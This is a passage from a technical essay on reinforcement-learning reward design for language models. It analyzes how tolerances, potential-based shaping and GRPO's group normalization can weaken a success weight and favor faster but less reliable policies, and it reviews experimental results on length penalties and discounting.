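A tolerance lets the auxiliary score count again, but it also lets the agent give up some success. With 1,000 attempts per policy, a tolerance of 2.7 points treats about 95% of true ties as ties. It would also usually treat a policy that is 2 points less reliable as tied, and that policy then wins if its auxiliary score is even slightly higher. A success weight of 37 has about the same worst case, a loss of 1/37 or 2.7 points, but under that weight a policy that is 2 points less reliable wins only if its average auxiliary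 score is at least 0.74 higher. The tolerance can therefore give up success for a smaller auxiliary gain, but it limits the loss even when the auxiliary score has no upper limit.

Losses within the tolerance can also add up during training. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, a policy that succeeds 88.5% of the time can replace one at 90%, and one at 87% can then replace that. The policy-gradient algorithms described above prevent this drift by comparing the success rate with the rate recorded when success stopped improving, rather than with the latest policy's rate.

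A designer could instead shrink the tolerance toward zero as the estimates improve. The supplement to *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* warns that this can fail if the tolerance shrinks faster than the estimation errors, because the agent may then mistake an error for a real difference and permanently exclude an equally good action. According to the paper, a slowly shrinking tolerance should work in practice, but a formal guarantee is only conjectured. Training also ends after finitely many steps, when the tolerance is still positive.

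The problem is much smaller for a planner with an accurate model. It also computes values to finite precision, so it has to treat nearly equal values as ties. But if that precision is one in a million, the loss in success probability over 50 steps is at most 0.005 percentage points.

### Auxiliary rewards that cancel

A designer who wants the auxiliary score only to speed up learning can avoid these comparisons. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analyzed in 1999, gives every state a number called its potential, Φ, such as the share of the task completed so far. Without discounting, each step earns an extra reward of

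Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Over an attempt, these rewards sum to the final potential minus the initial one, because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(initial state), which is the same for every attempt from that starting point. This adds the same constant to every policy's expected score, so it doesn't change how policies compare. The result holds in random environments, for any p* and for potentials of any size.

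A designer who sets the final potential to zero loses the credit for passed checks. In the alarm task of Ma and colleagues, an attempt that passes two of the three checks earns about 0.33 under their score. With a final potential of zero, the last step subtracts this credit, so the attempt scores 0, the same as one that only read the list of alarms. A success scores 1 instead of 1.5.

Ma and colleagues chose not to set the final potential to zero because their method learns partly by comparing the total scores of several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts fail and the shaping rewards cancel, the totals are equal and the comparison provides no information. Among the training groups in which every attempt failed, the attempts differed in progress in 54.9% of groups for the smallest model and 38.6% for the middle-sized one. Keeping these differences in the score meant giving up a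 guarantee that holds for every p*.

The cancellation also removes any preference among successes. If the robot's main road and scenic road both always reach the destination, potential-based shaping cannot make the faster one score higher. A designer who values speed still needs one of the other methods.

The final subtraction also has to apply no matter how an attempt ends. If an agent that runs out of turns keeps its progress reward, failures earn partial credit, and a less reliable policy can again score higher than a more reliable one.

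## What training does to the margin

The limits in the earlier sections assume that training finds the policy with the highest expected score. Real training usually stops well before reaching that policy, and it may not optimize the expected score. A widely used method for training language models rescales the scores for each task separately, which can cancel the success weight K.

### Scores relative to a group

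Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same task, often eight, and scores each one. It then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages produce larger changes. If all attempts in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

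When the mean is subtracted, the updates still point, on average, toward a higher expected score. Ma and colleagues note that they only shrink slightly, to 7/8 of their size in groups of eight.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that all attempts in a group share the same divisor, so the parts of a score keep their relative weights within the group while the size of the whole update changes. But the divisor differs between groups, so training magnifies small differences in one group and shrinks large ones in another. Success can therefore count for much less, relative to the auxiliary score, than the designer's K implies.

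The division also discards information. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example in which six combinations of rewards produce only two sets of advantages. This happens, for instance, when two attempts can each score 0, 1 or 2. If the scores tie, both advantages are zero. Otherwise, the higher-scoring attempt gets a fixed positive advantage and the other gets an equal negative one, whether the scores were 2 and 0 or 2 and 1.

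### Groups without a failure

If every attempt in a group succeeds, each scores K + a. The mean score also contains K, so the subtraction removes it:

advantage = (a − mean of a) ÷ standard deviation of a.

The scale of the auxiliary score cancels too. If a group has eight successes, four with an auxiliary score of 0.50 and four with 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1. A group with four failures and four equal successes produces the same advantages. A difference of 0.01 in the auxiliary score therefore changes the model as much as the difference between success and failure, even if K is a million.

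*APR* (2026) derives this result for a length penalty, showing that the penalty's coefficient hardly affects the update when all answers in a group are correct. *Think Right* (2025) gives correct answers a high reward to keep correctness the primary objective, but under GRPO that reward has no effect in groups where every answer is correct. The same cancellation occurs when every attempt fails, so small differences in partial credit also produce full-size updates.

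As a model becomes more reliable, more of its groups contain no failure. Suppose K = 1,000 and only successes can earn the auxiliary score. A careful attempt always succeeds but has an auxiliary score of 0. A hurried attempt fails 10% of the time and earns the maximum auxiliary score of 1 when it succeeds. The careful policy has the higher expected total score, 1,000 compared with 900.9. The table shows what happens in groups of eight with four attempts of each kind.

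| Hurried attempts that fail | Share of groups | Total advantage of the hurried attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | +4.0 |
| One | 29.2% | −1.5 |
| Two or more | 5.2% | −2.3 to −4.0 |

The hurried attempts' advantages add up to about +2.1 on average, so training makes hurrying more likely. Raising K to a million would change almost nothing, because a single failure in a group of eight can never have an advantage below −2.65. In groups with this even mix, hurrying becomes less likely only if hurried attempts fail more than about 25% of the time. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average total would be about −198, and training would make hurrying less likely.

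One remedy is to discard groups that contain no failures. *APR* recommends DAPO, a variant of GRPO that updates the model only from groups containing both correct and incorrect answers. In the example, this removes the first row of the table, and training then favors care.

Larger groups would contain failures more often, but they do not solve the problem when one network performs many tasks. In a large group, the average update for a task is the gradient of its expected score divided by the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose a model always solves an easy task, where auxiliary scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and solves a hard task half the time, where the standard deviation is about K/2. If a change to the network raises the auxiliary score on the easy task by x and lowers the chance of success on the hard task by y, the normalized gain is x/0.1 = 10x and the normalized loss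 is Ky/(K/2) = 2y. K cancels, so training behaves as if the success weight were 0.2. Saving 2% of the length limit on the easy task would outweigh any drop of less than 10 percentage points in the hard task's success rate.

### Successes below the mean

In a group with both successes and failures, K still affects the advantages, but a successful attempt can have a negative advantage. Suppose K = 1 and successes can earn a bonus of up to 1. Six fast successes score 2, one slow success scores 1, and one failure scores 0. The mean is 1.625, so the slow success has a negative advantage.

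| Attempt | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fast success (six attempts) | 2 | +0.54 |
| Slow success | 1 | −0.90 |
| Failure | 0 | −2.33 |

Training makes the slow success less likely, even though every success scores higher than the failure. Preventing this would require a K of at least 6, or at least 62 in a group of 64 with one failure, one slow success and 62 fast ones.

A negative update for a slow success moves probability toward the fast attempts, which is harmless if they are just as reliable. The update is harmful when the slow attempt succeeded because of its extra steps, or when the model needs similar steps on harder tasks.

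Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, designed a length penalty that prevents these negative updates. Their method uses the sampled answers to estimate the length at which an answer is most likely to be correct. Each correct answer loses λ points for every token above that length, and wrong answers always score 0. They set λ to the largest value that keeps every correct answer at or above the group's mean:

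λ = share of wrong answers ÷ (average excess length subtracted from the largest excess length),

where wrong answers count as having no excess.

For example, suppose seven of eight answers are correct, six of them have no excess, and one is 1,000 tokens too long. The average excess is 125 tokens, so λ = 0.125/875, or 1/7,000. The long answer loses 1/7 of a point and scores 0.857, which is exactly the group's mean. Its advantage is therefore zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. In a group without a failure, λ is zero and length has no effect, which also solves the problem with such groups.

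This still does not give invariance, because a rule about the direction of single updates does not determine which policy training favors. Suppose careful attempts fail 3% of the time and hurried, shorter ones fail 4%, and each group again contains four careful and four hurried attempts.

If one hurried attempt fails, the correct answers are longer on average than the whole group, so the estimated best length rises to that of the careful attempts. No answer is penalized, and the hurried attempts have a total advantage of −1.5. If one careful attempt fails, the estimate falls to the length of the hurried attempts. The three careful successes then have an advantage of zero, and the hurried attempts have a total advantage of +2.5. Careful attempts fail slightly less often, but each of their failures changes the model more, so on balance training makes hurrying more likely, even though no correct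 answer has a negative advantage.

In practice, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 60.7% to 61.9% while shortening its answers from 9,980 tokens to 5,169. With λ fixed at 0.001, accuracy fell to 57.5% and length to 3,644 tokens. This comparison does not isolate the effect of negative updates, because the fixed penalty also breaks the trajectory ranking (a correct answer more than 1,000 tokens too long scores below a wrong one) and often puts more pressure on the model to shorten its answers.

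### A ranking that holds and accuracy that falls

*HAPO* keeps every correct answer ranked above every wrong one throughout training. For each problem, it records h, the length of the shortest correct answer found so far, and adds a length reward to the 1 point for a correct answer. This reward is based on the cosine of (π/2) × length/h, which is positive below h, zero at h, and −1 at twice h or more. The length reward never falls below −0.7 for correct answers and never rises above 0 for wrong ones, so a wrong answer gains nothing from being shorter than h. Correct answers therefore score from 0.3 to 2 and wrong ones from −1 to 0.

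The gap is 0.3, the success spread is 1.7, and the failure spread is 1. By the general inequality, guaranteeing that a policy that is right 90% of the time scores higher on average than one that is right 85% of the time would require a gap of more than 30.9.

In the control runs, the same models trained on the same problems with a reward for correctness alone, so the length reward was the only difference. The table shows average accuracy and answer length on three mathematics benchmarks.

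| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | Correctness and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 64.1%, 7,710 tokens | 66.0%, 5,674 tokens | 62.2%, 3,937 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 70.8%, 4,764 tokens | 71.6%, 4,355 tokens | 66.3%, 3,205 tokens |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.5%, 1,681 tokens | 43.5%, 844 tokens | 41.0%, 694 tokens |

The length reward lowered accuracy by 3.8, 5.3 and 2.5 percentage points compared with the control. This is direct evidence that ranking successes above failures does not prevent accuracy from falling in practice, but it does not show that the best policy under this score is less accurate, since other effects of training could have caused the loss.

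A further experiment used a smaller weight for the length reward, which should have protected accuracy if the margin were the main cause of the drop in accuracy. The last two columns are for the first model.

| Weight on length | G | Gap needed to protect 90% from 85% | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 30.9 | 62.2% | 3,937 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 15.5 | 59.6% | 4,085 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 3.1 | 59.0% | 3,934 |
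| 0 | 1 | Any positive gap | 66.0% | 5,674 |

At a weight of 0.1 the gap was much closer to the required size, but accuracy was 3.2 points lower than at a weight of 1. *HAPO* suggests that GRPO's normalization may have partly offset the change in weight. In groups where every answer is correct, a weight of 0.1 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1, and the pressure to be brief disappears only if the length reward is removed.

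This explanation fits the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where groups without a failure should be most common. Accuracy there was 84.4% with no length reward, 79.1% at a weight of 1, and about 75% at the two smaller weights, which also gave the shortest answers. Normalization explains why a smaller weight might not help, but not why accuracy fell further. Part of that further drop may be chance, since the results don't include the spread across training runs.

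### Length rewards for correct answers or for all

*HAPO* penalizes long answers whether they are correct or wrong. Other methods reward brevity only in correct answers, and *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) adapts one method of each kind to GRPO. In the adapted method that applies the length reward to all answers, that reward lies between −α and α, so a correct answer scores at least 1 − α and a wrong one at most α. These bounds keep every correct answer above every wrong one only if α is below 0.5.

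Groups in which every answer is wrong give a reason to prefer the correct-only design. If length counts in wrong answers, the model can learn nothing from such a group except to make wrong answers shorter. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) analyzes two wrong answers and concludes that their advantages grow without limit as their lengths become more similar. With the formula given earlier, the advantages are always +1 and −1, but the update per token of difference grows without limit, so a difference of a few tokens can matter as much as a difference of a few thousand. Under a correct-only reward, both answers score the same and neither changes the model.

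*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each, keeping all other settings the same. It averages the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Length reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| All answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

Rewarding brevity only in correct answers shortened them without a visible loss of accuracy. But comparing this reward with one for brevity in all answers provides little evidence about the margin, because the all-answers reward can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. With the weights used, the shortest wrong answer can score about 1.29 and the longest correct one 1.05.

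The trained model's answers were also longer than with no length reward, although a policy that maximized the score would give many short wrong answers. Han and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals from correct and wrong answers. Answer length varied irregularly in their other settings too. When they rewarded only correct answers and raised the length weight from 0.9 to 1.5 times the correctness weight, the average length fell from 3,243 tokens to 2,710 near equal weights, then rose to 4,482.

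Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, found a collapse closer to what expected scores predict. They subtracted 0.001 points per token from every answer, right or wrong. The model's answers initially averaged about 5,000 tokens, so a typical correct answer scored 1 − 5 = −4, while an immediate wrong one scored almost 0. After about 100 training steps, both accuracy and length fell sharply. This fits the earlier example of giving up, except that here the scores didn't rank every correct answer above every wrong one to begin with.

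Their alternative adjusts the penalty during training, much as lexicographic reinforcement learning adjusts its multiplier. The penalty rises when accuracy is above a reference level and falls when it is below. With a reference of 62%, the penalty reached zero by about step 100. Answers became more than 50% shorter, and accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points. The model still collapsed when the reference was 50% or the penalty was adjusted too slowly.

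Even rewards with the same range can have different effects. *DRPO* (2025) tested three length rewards that all fall from 1 to 0 as an answer approaches the maximum length: a straight line, a concave curve and a cosine. The two curves tended to give higher accuracy but longer answers than the straight line. The gap and the spreads do not capture such differences, because they depend only on the ends of the range.

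### Progress and discounting in AppWorld

Ma and colleagues did three independent training runs for each experiment, which makes it easier to separate real effects from chance. They trained models of three sizes on 90 AppWorld tasks for 50 steps, sampling eight attempts at each of 25 tasks per step. They tested the models on 168 new tasks that used familiar applications and on 417 tasks that included unfamiliar ones.

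One comparison added final progress to the score, with c = 0.5, and changed nothing else about GRPO. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Test and score | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar applications, success only | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |
| Familiar applications, success and progress | 65.4 ± 4.1 | 74.8 ± 2.5 | 76.4 ± 1.4 |
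| Unfamiliar applications, success only | 46.5 ± 0.7 | 60.8 ± 2.4 | 66.7 ± 3.7 |
| Unfamiliar applications, success and progress | 47.8 ± 2.4 | 62.2 ± 3.0 | 65.1 ± 1.0 |

Adding progress did not consistently raise or lower success. Four of the six differences are positive and two are negative, and all are small compared with the variation between runs. Partial credit therefore did not noticeably reduce success here, although a loss of a point or two could have gone undetected.

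The full method uses the same total score but also gives each turn its own credit, equal to the outcome reward plus the progress made from that turn onward. It subtracts the mean from this credit without dividing by a standard deviation. On familiar applications, the three models completed 71.5%, 78.2% and 78.7% of tasks, which is 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 percentage points more than with the total score alone. Both versions have the same best policies, so the improvement must come from how the models learn.

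Discounting, which implicitly rewards speed, had a larger effect. Ma and colleagues applied it only to the credit for individual turns, either in all groups or just in those where every attempt succeeded.

| Where γ = 0.95 applies | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| Groups with only successes | 71.7 ± 3.8 | 73.6 ± 2.0 | 74.3 ± 3.0 |
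| Every group | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 65.1 ± 7.4 |

With discounting in every group, the drops for the two larger models are well beyond the usual variation between runs. Results also became less consistent, with the standard deviation for the largest model rising from 0.9 to 7.4. The 9-billion-parameter model's success rate halved on the hardest tasks and also fell from 95.2% to 88.6% on easy tasks and from 78.7% to 64.8% on medium ones.

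GiGPO, another training method, showed a similar pattern. Removing its discount raised the largest model's completion rate from 57.0% to 74.4% and the middle-sized model's from 69.8% to 75.3%, but left the smallest model's almost unchanged.

The middle row of the discounting table is the most informative. There, discounting applied only to groups with no failures, so it could only favor some successes over others, usually the shorter ones. The smallest model's average did not fall, but the two larger models each lost more than 4 points. The 9-billion-parameter model's success on hard tasks fell from 19.4% to 15.4%. This suggests that a preference for short attempts on tasks a model already solves can reduce its success on other tasks, but three runs per setting are too few to be conclusive.

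It supports the assumption in the earlier example of an easy and a hard task that a change learned on one can harm the other. It does not test the claim that K cancels, because the credit for single turns is computed without dividing by a standard deviation.

### The best policy or the path toward it

The losses from discounting resemble the earlier example, in which a faster, less reliable policy had the higher discounted score, but they cannot come from the best unrestricted policy. Because AppWorld is deterministic, an unrestricted policy could memorize the shortest solution to each training task. It would then succeed on every training task and get the highest possible score, with or without discounting.

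The losses might come from the best policy a single network can carry out within the limits described earlier. Among the policies it can carry out, discounting could favor one that skips useful checks. Attempts became shorter at every level of difficulty, and the largest losses in percentage points were on medium and hard tasks, as this explanation predicts.

The loss might also come from how the models were trained. In 50 steps of 25 tasks, they saw each training task only about 14 times, so they had probably not reached the best policy for any score. Discounting only the credit for single turns also gave the two parts of the training signal different objectives. All the reported losses are on tasks outside the training set, where success depends on how well the model generalizes. When Ma and colleagues compared their method with the two versions of GRPO, all three had similar success on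 the training tasks and differed mainly on new ones.

In *HAPO*'s control, a score that ranked every successful trajectory above every failed one reduced accuracy for all three models. The discounting results suggest that a preference among successes can reduce success elsewhere. The gains from *SmartThinker* and the collapse under a fixed length penalty fit the theory but have other plausible explanations.

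None of these experiments tests whether the policy with the highest expected score is less reliable than another available policy, because none of them identifies either policy. Planning researchers can identify both in small problems such as the river, where they know every probability and can compute the best policy exactly. For a language model, a closer test would be to train on tasks with known random outcomes, using several values of K, until results stopped improving, and then measure success on the same tasks. Training at each value of K with and without dividing by the standard deviation would show how much of any loss came from the score and how much from the normalization.
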